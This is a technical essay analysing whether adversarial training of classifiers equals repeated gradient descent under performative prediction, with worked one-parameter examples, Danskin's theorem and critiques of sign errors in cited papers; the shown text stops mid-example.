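# Adversarial training as repeated gradient descent under model-dependent data, and its link to performative stability

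## What are adversarial training and performative prediction, and what link has been claimed?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. The trainer alters each training input, within set limits, so that the current model does badly on it, adjusts the model on the altered inputs, and then repeats both steps with the adjusted model. Performative prediction is a theory of learning, begun in 2020, for cases where using a model changes the data it is later applied to, as when a bank's credit score affects who repays. Researchers developed the two largely separately, but in both, the data depend on the model.

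A February 2026 survey of performative prediction makes a stronger claim. It says that adversarial training is equivalent to repeated gradient descent, one of the two basic algorithms in performative prediction, and that robustness to attack corresponds to performative stability. If this were right, performative prediction's theorems about when retraining converges and how good the resulting model is would also apply to adversarial training.

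### Training against an attacker

A model, for present purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Given an input x, say an image, it returns a guess at the label y, say "cat". A loss ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how bad the guess is. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss over a fixed distribution D of inputs and labels, and the usual tool is gradient descent. The gradient ∇ℓ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the trainer moves θ a little way downhill:

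θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[∇ℓ(x, y; θₜ)], with (x, y) ∼ D

Here E is the average over the distribution named on the right, t counts the steps, and η is the step size. (In practice the average runs over a small random batch of examples.)

A low average loss gives little protection against inputs chosen to cause mistakes. An adversarial example is an input changed within set limits to raise a given model's loss. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) dates their discovery to work by Szegedy and others in 2013, and describes what followed as an arms race between attacks and defences. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When a simple attack could shift each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy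 fell to 6.4%.

Their paper also gave the field its standard statement of what a defence should achieve:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with (x, y) ∼ D

For each input, an attacker who knows θ picks the change δ that increases the loss most, subject to a size limit r, the attack radius. (Papers usually write ε for this limit, but ε has another meaning in performative prediction.) For images, the limit is usually on how much any single pixel may change. The average of these maximized losses is the worst-case loss of θ, and the trainer wants the θ that minimizes it. This min-max objective is appealing because it is not specific to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change will fool the model, including changes that nobody has thought of yet.

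Finding the most damaging δ exactly is out of reach for a neural network, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel by the full r in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ))

The gradient here is with respect to the input, since the attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. To check how good this approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. This is their main reason for thinking that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This result doesn't rule out a rare change that produces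 a much higher loss but that gradients fail to find.

Training then runs as a loop:

1. Attack: for each example (x, y) in the batch, run PGD against the current model θₜ to get an altered input x′, and keep the label y.
2. Update: take one gradient step on the altered examples, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[∇ℓ(x′, y; θₜ)].
3. Repeat: attack the new model θₜ₊₁ from the original inputs, and so on.

In the update step, the trainer treats x′ as ordinary data. The attacker would have produced a different x′ for a different θ, but the gradient in step 2 does not include this dependence.

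Adversarial training makes networks more robust but lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The 45.8% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, because an attack may miss a change that would have worked. This was a serious problem for later defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a stronger battery of attacks called AutoAttack and found robustness overstated by more than ten percentage points in most cases. Researchers still build on adversarial training. *Improving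 Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, presents an add-on for adversarially trained networks and treats some loss of accuracy on clean images as a common trade-off.

### When the model changes the data

The standard example of performative prediction is a bank that issues loans. In *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2020), the bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction itself raises the risk of default. Applicants may also change their own behaviour to get a better score, a case that has its own literature, known as strategic classification. Either way, the bank later finds that its data have shifted and retrains its model, as most organisations do.

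Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the worry that predictions change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even after it is published. Performative stability applies the same idea to models with parameters.

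The central device is the distribution map, a rule D that gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of data that arises once that model is in use. The map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. How strongly the data react is the map's sensitivity, ε, which bounds how far the induced distribution can move per unit change in the parameters:

W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − φ‖ for all θ and φ

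W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the data distribution does not depend on the model, and ordinary learning theory applies.

Write z for a data point (x, y). The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it induces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ∼ D(θ)

The parameters occur twice in this formula, in the loss and in the distribution, and most of the theory is about pulling these two roles apart. The decoupled risk does so by letting one model generate the data and another make the predictions:

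DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z ∼ D(θ)

So PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). The first argument produces the data and the second is the model under evaluation. (Not everyone keeps to this order. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, use the reverse.)

There are then two reasonable things to want from a model. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ induces:

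DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) for every φ

It is performatively optimal if no other model does better on the data which that other model would induce:

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(φ, φ) for every φ

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a bank can check whether its model is stable by fitting the best model to data collected while its current model is in use, and seeing whether the new model does better on those data. Checking whether the current model is optimal is much harder, because these data generally don't show how another model would perform on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe. A model with lower loss may well exist, but the bank can't identify it from the data it has.

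Two procedures aim at stable models. Full retraining, which the literature calls repeated risk minimization, fits the best model to the data induced by the previous one, deploys it, and starts again:

θₜ₊₁ = the φ that minimises DPR(θₜ, φ)

Repeated gradient descent takes only a single step before collecting fresh data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z ∼ D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues add a projection that keeps θ inside the set of allowed parameters. Otherwise, repeated gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent with D(θₜ) in place of D. The learner samples from the current distribution, treats it as fixed, and steps down the gradient of the loss. This is the gradient of the decoupled risk with respect to its second argument only. The gradient of the performative risk has another term, which accounts for how the data distribution changes with θ, and repeated gradient descent omits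 it.

Neither procedure changes a stable model, provided that the best fit to that model's data is unique. Whether the procedures reach a stable model depends on conditions on the loss and on ε. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, also define stability as a fixed point of retraining, and note that if the distribution map is unrestricted, a stable model can be very hard to compute or may not exist.

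### A coin that reacts to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models are different things. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell it as a story about loans, which is easier to follow. Each applicant has one feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and either repays (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). The bank predicts the chance of repayment as ½ + θX and pays a squared loss for its errors. The true chance is

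½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the difference that X makes anyway and ε is the strength of the reaction to the bank's model. A short calculation shows that this ε is also exactly the sensitivity defined above.

Since (Y − ½)² is always ¼ and X² is always 1, the decoupled risk works out as

DPR(θ, φ) = ¼ − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ²

For fixed θ, the best φ is μ + εθ. A stable model is its own best response, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Setting φ = θ before minimising gives the performative risk, ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². The optimal model minimises this risk, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

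When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25 and a performative risk of 0.1875, while the optimal model has θ ≈ 0.33 and a performative risk of about 0.1833. Starting from θ = 0, full retraining moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, converging to 0.25. Repeated gradient descent with η = 0.25 converges to the same value more slowly, moving to 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196. Both methods settle at 0.25 even though the performative risk is still falling there as θ grows. Its slope at that point is −0.1, which is exactly the term that repeated gradient descent leaves out.

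Retraining will even lead a bank away from the optimum. Suppose the bank starts at θ ≈ 0.33. The best fit to its current data is θ ≈ 0.267, which would cut the loss on those data from 0.183 to 0.179. But once the bank deploys the new model, applicants react to it and the loss rises to 0.186.

The larger θ does better because it makes people easier to predict. Moving from the stable to the optimal model raises the repayment rate of applicants with X = +1 from 75% to about 77%, and lowers that of applicants with X = −1 from 25% to about 23%. The bank gains accuracy by pushing the population toward a distribution that suits its model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. In this theory, "optimal" means only that the model has the lowest loss for whoever deploys it.

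### What the survey claims

The February 2026 survey links the two subjects in a short passage about finding better test cases for performative prediction. It reasonably treats adversarial attacks as defining a distribution map. An adversarial example is made to defeat a particular model, so it depends on that model's parameters θ, and making such examples for a whole dataset yields a distribution that changes with θ. The survey recommends attacks as more realistic than the maps now in use, and then makes two further claims.

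The first is about algorithms. Adversarial training, which replaces training samples with their adversarial versions during gradient descent, "is equivalent to Repeated Gradient Descent in performative prediction". This is a one-sentence assertion. The passage does not include a side-by-side comparison of the two updates, the distribution map that makes them match, or any conditions.

The second claim, which is worded more cautiously, concerns what the algorithms are meant to find. The equivalence "suggests a deeper conceptual correspondence", in which adversarial robustness, the ability to stay accurate under adversarial changes, "parallels performative stability". This claim also comes without a theorem, and "parallels" is not defined. The two claims are largely independent. Two procedures can take identical steps while their users want different things from the result, so proving the equivalence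 would not by itself establish the parallel.

The survey's details are looser than a proof would need. It defines an adversarial example as the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, whereas Mądry and colleagues fix the allowed size of the change, r, and look for the highest loss. The smallest-change rule moves an input just across the model's decision boundary, however far away that is, while the highest-loss rule raises the loss as much as r allows, so the two rules give different distribution maps. The survey also cites Dong and colleagues as having already used adversarial responses in this way, but the formula it gives moves each input *down* the gradient of the loss, which would help the classifier. The formula in the cited paper has the same problem. The paper's text describes agents who alter their features to cause false predictions, but in the printed formula their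 changes make the correct label more certain. Both are presumably sign errors and easy to fix.

An earlier paper, *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024), also connects performative prediction with adversarially robust classification, and does so mathematically. It studies a classifier whose deployment shifts the features of one class, assumes that more accurate models make the task harder, and rewrites the minimisation of performative risk as a min-max problem. But minimising performative risk means looking for an *optimal* model. The survey's parallel is with stability, and in the coin example the stable and optimal models were different.

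The word "robust" adds to the confusion because it has a different meaning in each field. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the survey, describe a stable point as "a robust solution to the distribution shift". They mean that the model needs no retraining after the data have reacted to it, whereas in adversarial training a robust model is one whose loss stays low under the worst-case attack. A model could in principle be robust in one sense and not in the other.

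Is a step of adversarial training a step of repeated gradient descent, and if so, for which distribution map? Repeated gradient descent does not account for how the data change with the model, which kept it from reaching the lowest risk in the coin example. Adversarial training does not account for how the attack changes with the model, so does it miss the lowest worst-case loss in the same way? Is a performatively stable model robust, and is a robust model performatively stable? It is also unclear whether real attacks meet the conditions under which retraining settles, and how much of the link remains when the model is a neural network, the attack is approximate, or a person rather than an algorithm responds to the model.

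## Is a step of adversarial training a step of repeated gradient descent?

A step of adversarial training is a step of repeated gradient descent if the trainer generates new attacks against the current model at every step and computes the gradient with those attacks held fixed. The two updates then have the same formula, and the proof takes a few lines. Adversarial training is only a special case of repeated gradient descent, so the survey's word "equivalent" is too strong.

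### The adversarial distribution map

Repeated gradient descent needs a distribution map, so the first job is to say what data a model θ induces when an attacker responds to it. Perdomo and colleagues give a recipe for strategic classification that is easy to adapt. They draw a person from a fixed base distribution, let that person pick the features that serve them best against the current classifier, and keep the person's label. For adversarial training, an attack takes the person's place:

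1. Draw (x, y) from fixed base data, D₀.
2. Run the attack against θ to get an altered input, x′ = A(x, y; θ).
3. Return (x′, y).

The returned pairs have distribution D(θ), and the adversarial distribution map is the rule that assigns D(θ) to θ. The parameters enter only in step 2. The map belongs to a family of maps that transform samples from a fixed base distribution in a way that depends on θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), the survey behind the claim, describes this family and says that it covers almost all the maps in the literature.

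The recipe does not specify the attack A. In the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, A adds the change of size at most r that raises the loss most. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) independently describes adversarial examples as a type of performative shift, and its attacker also does as much damage as possible within an allowed set.

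If several changes tie for the highest loss, A needs a rule for choosing among them, and different rules can give different maps. A distribution map can allow random starting points, since they can count as part of the draw in step 1. But it has no memory. The usual attack has none either, since Mądry and colleagues choose a new random start each time an example comes up. An attack that resumed from the changes it had found against earlier models would produce data that depend on the history of training. Modeling it would require what Kehrenberg and colleagues call stateful performative prediction, in which the new distribution depends on both the previous distribution and the model.

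### The two updates side by side

Repeated gradient descent on this map is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[∇ℓ(x′, y; θₜ)], with (x′, y) ∼ D(θₜ)

Adversarial training is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · E[∇ℓ(A(x, y; θₜ), y; θₜ)], with (x, y) ∼ D₀

In both, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, with the altered input held fixed. By construction, drawing from D(θₜ) just means drawing from D₀ and applying the attack. So the average of any function over D(θₜ) equals the average over D₀ of the same function applied after the attack. Take ∇ℓ( · ; θₜ) as the function and the two right-hand sides are equal. If both procedures start from the same θ₀ and use the same step sizes, they pass through exactly the same models. (If the parameters have to stay inside some allowed set, both need the same projection.)

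The argument requires only that the gradients and averages exist, whatever the loss, the model or the quality of the attack. It applies to neural networks as well as linear models. It also holds with momentum or any other refinement that takes the gradient as its input, as long as both procedures use it, since their gradients are identical. Because the argument is so general, the identity alone can't establish that the steps lead to a good model.

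Both conditions matter. If the trainer updates θₜ on examples made to defeat θₜ₋₁, the data come from D(θₜ₋₁), and the step is no longer a step of repeated gradient descent as defined. The second condition concerns what the trainer differentiates. Cyffers and colleagues derive the full gradient of the performative risk for maps that transform a fixed base. In the present notation it is

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(x′, y; θ)] + E[Jᵀ ∇ₓ′ ℓ(x′, y; θ)]

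where x′ = A(x, y; θ) and J is the matrix of slopes of x′ with respect to θ. The first term is the one that repeated gradient descent uses. The second measures how much the loss changes because the attack moves the input when θ moves. PGD is itself a sequence of computations on θ and x, so a trainer could in principle have the software differentiate through it and so include the second term. That would be a different algorithm, aimed at the performative risk itself.

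The formula of Cyffers and colleagues requires a differentiable, invertible transformation. Attacks often do not meet this requirement, so here the formula identifies the missing term but is not a theorem about adversarial training.

### A one-parameter example

A model with a single parameter makes all of this easy to check by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is x = ym, where m is a fixed positive number, the feature mean. The model predicts the sign of θx, and its loss is

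ℓ = −yθx + θ²/2

The first term lowers the loss when θx agrees with the label, and the second stops θ from growing without limit. With no attacker, the expected loss is −mθ + θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = m.

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of size at most r to the input, which adds −yθδ to the loss. If θ is positive, the most damaging choice is δ = −yr, which pushes the input toward the other class and gives x′ = y(m − r). If θ is negative, the attacker pushes the other way and x′ = y(m + r). At θ = 0 the input has no effect on the loss, so every allowed δ gives the same loss. The altered data therefore jump as θ passes through zero, and the map is not differentiable there.

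Take m = 1 and r = 0.5, and start at θ = 1, where ordinary training would end up. The attack turns x = y into x′ = 0.5y. The slope of the loss at the altered input is −yx′ + θ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, since y² is always 1. With a step size of 0.1, adversarial training moves to

θ = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Repeated gradient descent starts from the induced distribution D(1), which contains only two kinds of point, an input of 0.5 with label +1 and an input of −0.5 with label −1. The decoupled risk on this distribution is DPR(1, φ) = −0.5φ + φ²/2. Its slope in φ at φ = 1 is again 0.5, so the step also ends at 0.95. The next two steps give 0.905 and 0.8645. After t steps the parameter is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, which approaches 0.5.

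### Different attacks, different maps

The smallest-change attack in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues has no size limit, and it leads to a different result in the one-parameter example. The prediction flips when the input crosses zero, so this attack moves every input from y to just past zero. That change is slightly larger than 1, about twice what r = 0.5 permits. Training against the attack takes θ from 1 to about 0.9 and then toward 0, where the model can hardly tell the classes apart.

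Even with the limit r = 0.5 added, the survey's rule differs from the highest-loss attack. No permitted change flips any prediction, so an attacker who cares only about flips leaves the data unchanged, and θ stays at 1. The highest-loss attacker still alters every input, because it can raise the loss without causing a mistake. The survey's formula also requires the new prediction to differ from the original prediction rather than from the true label, so with two classes, a successful attack on an input that the model already gets wrong corrects the error.

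A third attack moves the input in proportion to the gradient of the loss, following the formula the survey takes from Dong and colleagues, with its sign corrected. With a multiplier of 0.5, this gives x′ = (1 − 0.5θ)y. At θ = 1, the altered data and the first training step are the same as under the highest-loss attack. But this attack weakens as θ shrinks, and training ends at a different value of θ.

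| Attack | Altered input when θ > 0 | θ after one step from 1 | Value that θ approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | y | 1 | 1 |
| Highest loss within r = 0.5 | 0.5y | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Change proportional to the gradient | (1 − 0.5θ)y | 0.95 | 0.667 |
| Smallest change that flips the prediction | just past 0 | about 0.9 | about 0 |

Each row is repeated gradient descent on a different map, so the survey's claim is incomplete unless it specifies the attack. The map must come from the attack the trainer actually runs. If that attack is weak, the identity holds for its map but not for the worst case.

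### Minibatches, reused attacks and clean data

In practice, trainers replace the exact average with an average over a small batch. Perdomo and colleagues define a version of repeated gradient descent that collects a finite number of samples from D(θₜ) and takes the gradient step on those. Adversarial training on a freshly attacked minibatch does the same, except that trainers usually go through the same training set many times. The base data D₀ are then the training set, plus any random crops and flips the trainer applies, rather than the wider population of images, so a model that is stable on this map need not be stable on new images.

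How often the attacker sees the new model also matters. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes updating a model, which leaves the data unchanged, from deploying it, which makes the data shift, and compares two deployment schedules. Under greedy deployment, the learner draws one example, takes one gradient step and deploys the result. Under lazy deployment, the learner takes several steps on examples induced by the last deployed model before deploying again.

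In adversarial training, giving the model's current parameters to the attack corresponds to deploying the model. The standard loop does this after every update, so it is greedy deployment with a batch instead of a single example. Reusing an attack over several updates is closer to lazy deployment. To match lazy deployment exactly, the trainer would have to keep a copy of the old model and use it to attack *new* base examples at each step. A trainer who reuses one altered batch is instead learning repeatedly from the same small sample of D(θₜ).

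In the one-parameter example, reusing the attacked data makes no difference under the highest-loss attack as long as θ stays positive, because the attack is the same for every positive θ. Under the proportional attack, two updates on the data induced by θ = 1 give θ = 0.905, while attacking again after the first update gives θ = 0.9075. The difference is tiny here, but lazy deployment approaches full retraining as the number of updates between deployments grows, and full retraining against an attacker can behave very differently from repeated gradient descent.

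Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied the lazy schedule because deploying a model in a large production system is expensive. Under their conditions, the greedy error bound falls like 1/k after k deployments, while the lazy bound can fall like 1/k² or faster if the learner takes enough steps between deployments. Leaving constants aside, reducing the error to one ten-thousandth would take 10,000 greedy deployments or 100 lazy ones, though the lazy schedule uses far more samples. In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the data depended weakly on the model, and lazy deployment when the dependence was strong.

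Adversarial trainers have a similar reason to reuse their data, though what they would save is computing time. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Mądry and colleagues, the attack takes seven gradient steps on the input for every step the trainer takes on the parameters. About seven of every eight gradient computations therefore go to the attack, and reusing its output would save most of them.

Mixing in clean data leaves the identity intact. If a share λ of each batch is unaltered, the map becomes

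λD₀ + (1 − λ)D(θ)

which is still a distribution map, only with a milder reaction to θ. With half the data clean in the one-parameter example, the average input is 0.75y, the first step goes from 1 to 0.975, and training approaches 0.75.

Other variants satisfy the identity only in a trivial sense. Mądry and colleagues mention earlier work that trained networks on attacks against other, similar networks. If all the altered examples come from other networks that stay fixed, the data don't depend on θ. The map is then constant, and repeated gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on the altered dataset. The same is true if a trainer attacks an early version of the model once and uses those examples for the rest of the run.

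### Where the two settings differ

Every run of adversarial training that meets the two conditions is a run of repeated gradient descent, but some runs of repeated gradient descent are not adversarial training. In the coin example, the bank's model changed the labels and left the features alone. An adversarial map changes the inputs and always keeps the original label, so no attack could reproduce the bank's data.

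Keeping the label is a modelling choice that makes sense only if the label is still correct for the altered input. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey. If the original image showed a cat, the map would still label the grey square "cat". In the one-parameter example, the original label also stops being correct once r is larger than m, because the attack then moves each input to the other class's side.

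The intermediate models in adversarial training also have no users, so a bad one wastes only computing time, whereas a bank's intermediate models set interest rates for real borrowers. The attack responds to each new model at once, but loan applicants may take years to adapt, and the bank has to wait for them before it can see D(θ).

The largest difference is in what the learner knows. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish samples that are hard to obtain, because they come from deploying a model in the world, from samples that are easy to obtain, because they come from a simulation. They judge that full retraining and repeated gradient descent are practical only with the easily obtained samples. They also know of no work that has collected a distribution map by deploying a series of models. In adversarial training, samples are normally easy to obtain, because the trainer has the attack's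 code and can run it against any θ, including models that training will never reach.

An adversarial trainer already knows the map from models to data distributions, which undercuts one of the main reasons for using repeated gradient descent. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the learner doesn't know this map, and *SPRINT* (2025), a paper on stochastic methods for performative prediction, notes that gradient descent with greedy deployment needs no explicit knowledge of it. To estimate a model's performative risk, an adversarial trainer only has to attack the model and measure the loss. A bank can't estimate the risk this way for a model it has never used.

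The learner studied by Kirev and colleagues is in a more similar position. It has data only from before the reaction, knows what form the reaction will take, and has to choose a model that will do well afterwards. Their target is the lowest performative risk, not stability. A bank that runs repeated gradient descent leaves out its own effect on the data because it doesn't know it, whereas an adversarial trainer leaves out its effect even though it could at least approximate it.

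## Does that step lower the worst-case loss?

A small enough step of adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is non-zero, the attack always finds the most damaging change, and each input has only one such change. The step is computed with the attack held fixed, even though the attack changes with the model, but under these conditions this still gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss. When several changes tie for the most damage, even an arbitrarily small step can raise the worst-case loss, contrary to a claim in the paper that made the method standard.

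### The term that repeated gradient descent omits

In terms of the decoupled risk, the full gradient of the performative risk is

∇PR(θ) = ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) + ∇₁DPR(θ, θ)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the model under evaluation and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the model that generates the data. Repeated gradient descent uses only ∇₂.

Izzo, Ying and Zou, in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), found a way to estimate the other term from samples. They assume that the data have a density p(z; f(θ)) of known form, for example a mixture of bell curves whose centres f(θ) move with the model. The omitted term is then

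∇₁DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p(z; f(θ))], with z ∼ D(θ)

∇ log p measures how much more or less common each data point becomes as θ changes, and the formula weights that by the loss at the point. The algorithm starts with several steps of repeated gradient descent, estimating f from a fresh sample at each one. It then uses those estimates to work out how f responds to θ, and from then on it descends along both terms.

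Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, without the second term, repeated gradient descent can find only a stable point. In the coin example, that point was not optimal.

### Why the omitted term is zero for a worst-case attack

Suppose the attack is exact, so that it always finds a permitted change with the highest loss. The performative risk of θ is then the same thing as its worst-case loss. Now keep θ as the model under evaluation, but let the attacker prepare the inputs against some other model φ. Those inputs still respect the attack radius, so they can't hurt θ more than inputs made against θ itself:

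DPR(φ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every φ

As φ varies, the left-hand side peaks at φ = θ. A smooth function is flat at its peak, so ∇₁DPR(θ, θ) = 0. Loan applicants are not trying to maximise the bank's loss, so the omitted term need not be zero in the coin example.

This argument assumes that the left-hand side is smooth in φ, and attacks can jump. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, avoids the assumption. For a single example, write g(θ, δ) = ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), and let M(θ) be the maximum of g over all permitted δ. The theorem requires the set of permitted changes to be closed and bounded, and the gradient ∇g with respect to θ to vary continuously with both θ and δ. The slope of M in any direction h is then

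M′(θ; h) = max of hᵀ∇g(θ, δ) over every δ that attains the maximum at θ

If only one change δ\* attains the maximum, the slope of M in every direction h is hᵀ∇g(θ, δ\*). So M has an ordinary gradient equal to ∇g(θ, δ\*). Adversarial training computes this gradient when it holds the attack fixed.

If δ\* is held fixed while θ varies, the loss under that change never exceeds M, and it equals M at the current θ. The two curves touch there without crossing, so they have the same slope at that point, provided that both have a slope there. M does because the maximiser is unique, which keeps the most damaging change for nearby models close to δ\* and prevents a jump to a distant change where the loss has a different slope. The same result holds for the average over all examples if the maximiser is unique for almost every example and the gradients are bounded.

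In the one-parameter example with m = 1 and r = 0.5, the worst-case loss for positive θ is −0.5θ + θ²/2. Its slope at θ = 1 is 0.5, the same as the slope of the decoupled risk that produced the first training step. That step, from 1 to 0.95, lowers the worst-case loss from 0 to about −0.024. Training approaches θ = 0.5, where the worst-case loss reaches its minimum of −0.125.

Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for adversarial training, but PGD doesn't solve the maximisation exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, and relies instead on the method's good results in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set of changes to the input, so the step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This argument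 is correct but weak, because the same step could raise the loss for changes outside the set.

### Attacks that do less than the worst

The omitted term vanishes only if the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. The attack proportional to the gradient instead maximises the loss minus a cost of δ² in the one-parameter example, where it turns x = y into x′ = (1 − 0.5θ)y. The performative risk under this attack is −θ + θ², which has a slope of 1 at θ = 1. Repeated gradient descent uses a slope of only 0.5 there, because it omits the other 0.5, which reflects how a smaller θ would also weaken the attack. Training settles at θ ≈ 0.667, where the performative risk is −0.222, higher than the −0.25 at θ = 0.5.

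Repeated gradient descent here minimises the attacker's objective, which is the loss minus the attacker's cost. In effect, the trainer treats an increase in the attacker's cost as a reduction in its own loss. The objective equals −θ + 0.75θ², which is lowest at θ = 2/3. Danskin's theorem applies to it because the cost formula doesn't contain θ.

Dong and colleagues bound how far from the optimum repeated gradient descent can end up when the omitted term isn't zero. They work in the limit of very small steps, where descent becomes a continuous flow, and treat the omitted term as a disturbance to the flow that follows the full gradient of the performative risk. Suppose the risk grows roughly quadratically around a local minimum θ\*, and the disturbance is never larger than a‖θ − θ\*‖ + b. If a is small enough compared with the curvature, a disturbed flow that starts near θ\* approaches it exponentially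 fast until it is within a distance proportional to b, and then stays that close.

The proportional attack has a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. An earlier version of the paper, by Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, has a bound that works out at 0.167 for these values, which is exactly the distance from 0.5 to 0.667. (The later version allows for less regular risks, and its bound is looser, at about 0.54.)

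Dong and colleagues also prove that the flow reaches the minimum itself if the disturbance never points in a direction that increases the performative risk. The proportional attack meets this condition below θ = 0.5 but not above it. An exact worst-case attack with unique maximisers also meets it, because the disturbance is then zero.

These guarantees are local, so the starting point matters. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 or 1, and it becomes more likely to be 1 as the model's prediction rises. Predicting 0 and predicting 1 are each optimal and stable. The theory guarantees that every start within 0.21 of zero leads to 0, and in simulation every start below 0.23 did. Dong and Ratliff simulate a company where members of a group apply less often if the company has hired few of them. They compare two starting classifiers, and training from either one led to a classifier that ignored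 group membership. But when the starting classifier was unfavourable to the group, the group's share of applicants had dwindled by then.

The adversarial agents that Dong and colleagues describe are a thin precedent for using attacks as distribution maps. The paper plots the performative risk and its gradients for a one-dimensional case but reports no training run, and the sign error in its formula has a large effect. As printed, an agent with feature z and label y picks the z′ that minimises

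−yθz′ + (k/2)(z′ − z)²

The solution is z′ = z + yθ/k. With the paper's k = 0.4 and with θ = 1, an agent at z = y would cut the classifier's loss from 0.31 to 0.03. An attack should raise the loss, and with a minus sign, z′ = z − yθ/k, the loss rises to 1.70.

The wrong sign would reverse the result of training. In the one-parameter example, θ would rise from 1 to 2, because the model would now lower its loss on the data by relying more on its one feature.

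| How the data respond | Slope used at θ = 1 | Slope omitted at θ = 1 | Training approaches | Lowest performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest loss within r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | at 0.5 |
| In proportion to the gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | at 0.5 |
| The same, with the sign as printed | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | none: it falls without limit |

### When several changes tie

Mądry and colleagues went further than Danskin's theorem allows. They inferred that a small step against the gradient at *any* maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. Their proof takes h to be the gradient at one maximiser. By Danskin's formula, the slope of M along h is at least hᵀh, which is positive, so M rises along h. They conclude that M must fall along −h.

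That would follow if M were smooth, but M can have a kink where changes tie, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink, as |θ| does at zero. The formula has to be applied again for −h, because another tied change may have a gradient that points the other way. A direction d is certain to lower M only if dᵀ∇g is negative for *every* tied change.

In the one-parameter example with r = 1.5, the step can fail to lower the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where all permitted changes give the same loss. Their gradients range from −2.5 to 0.5, so nearly all are non-zero, but no step can lower the worst-case loss because it is already at its minimum.

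The inference can also fail where a descent direction does exist. Take a model with two parameters and an attacker with two options, which produce these losses:

- option A: θ₁ + 2θ₂
- option B: θ₁ − 2θ₂

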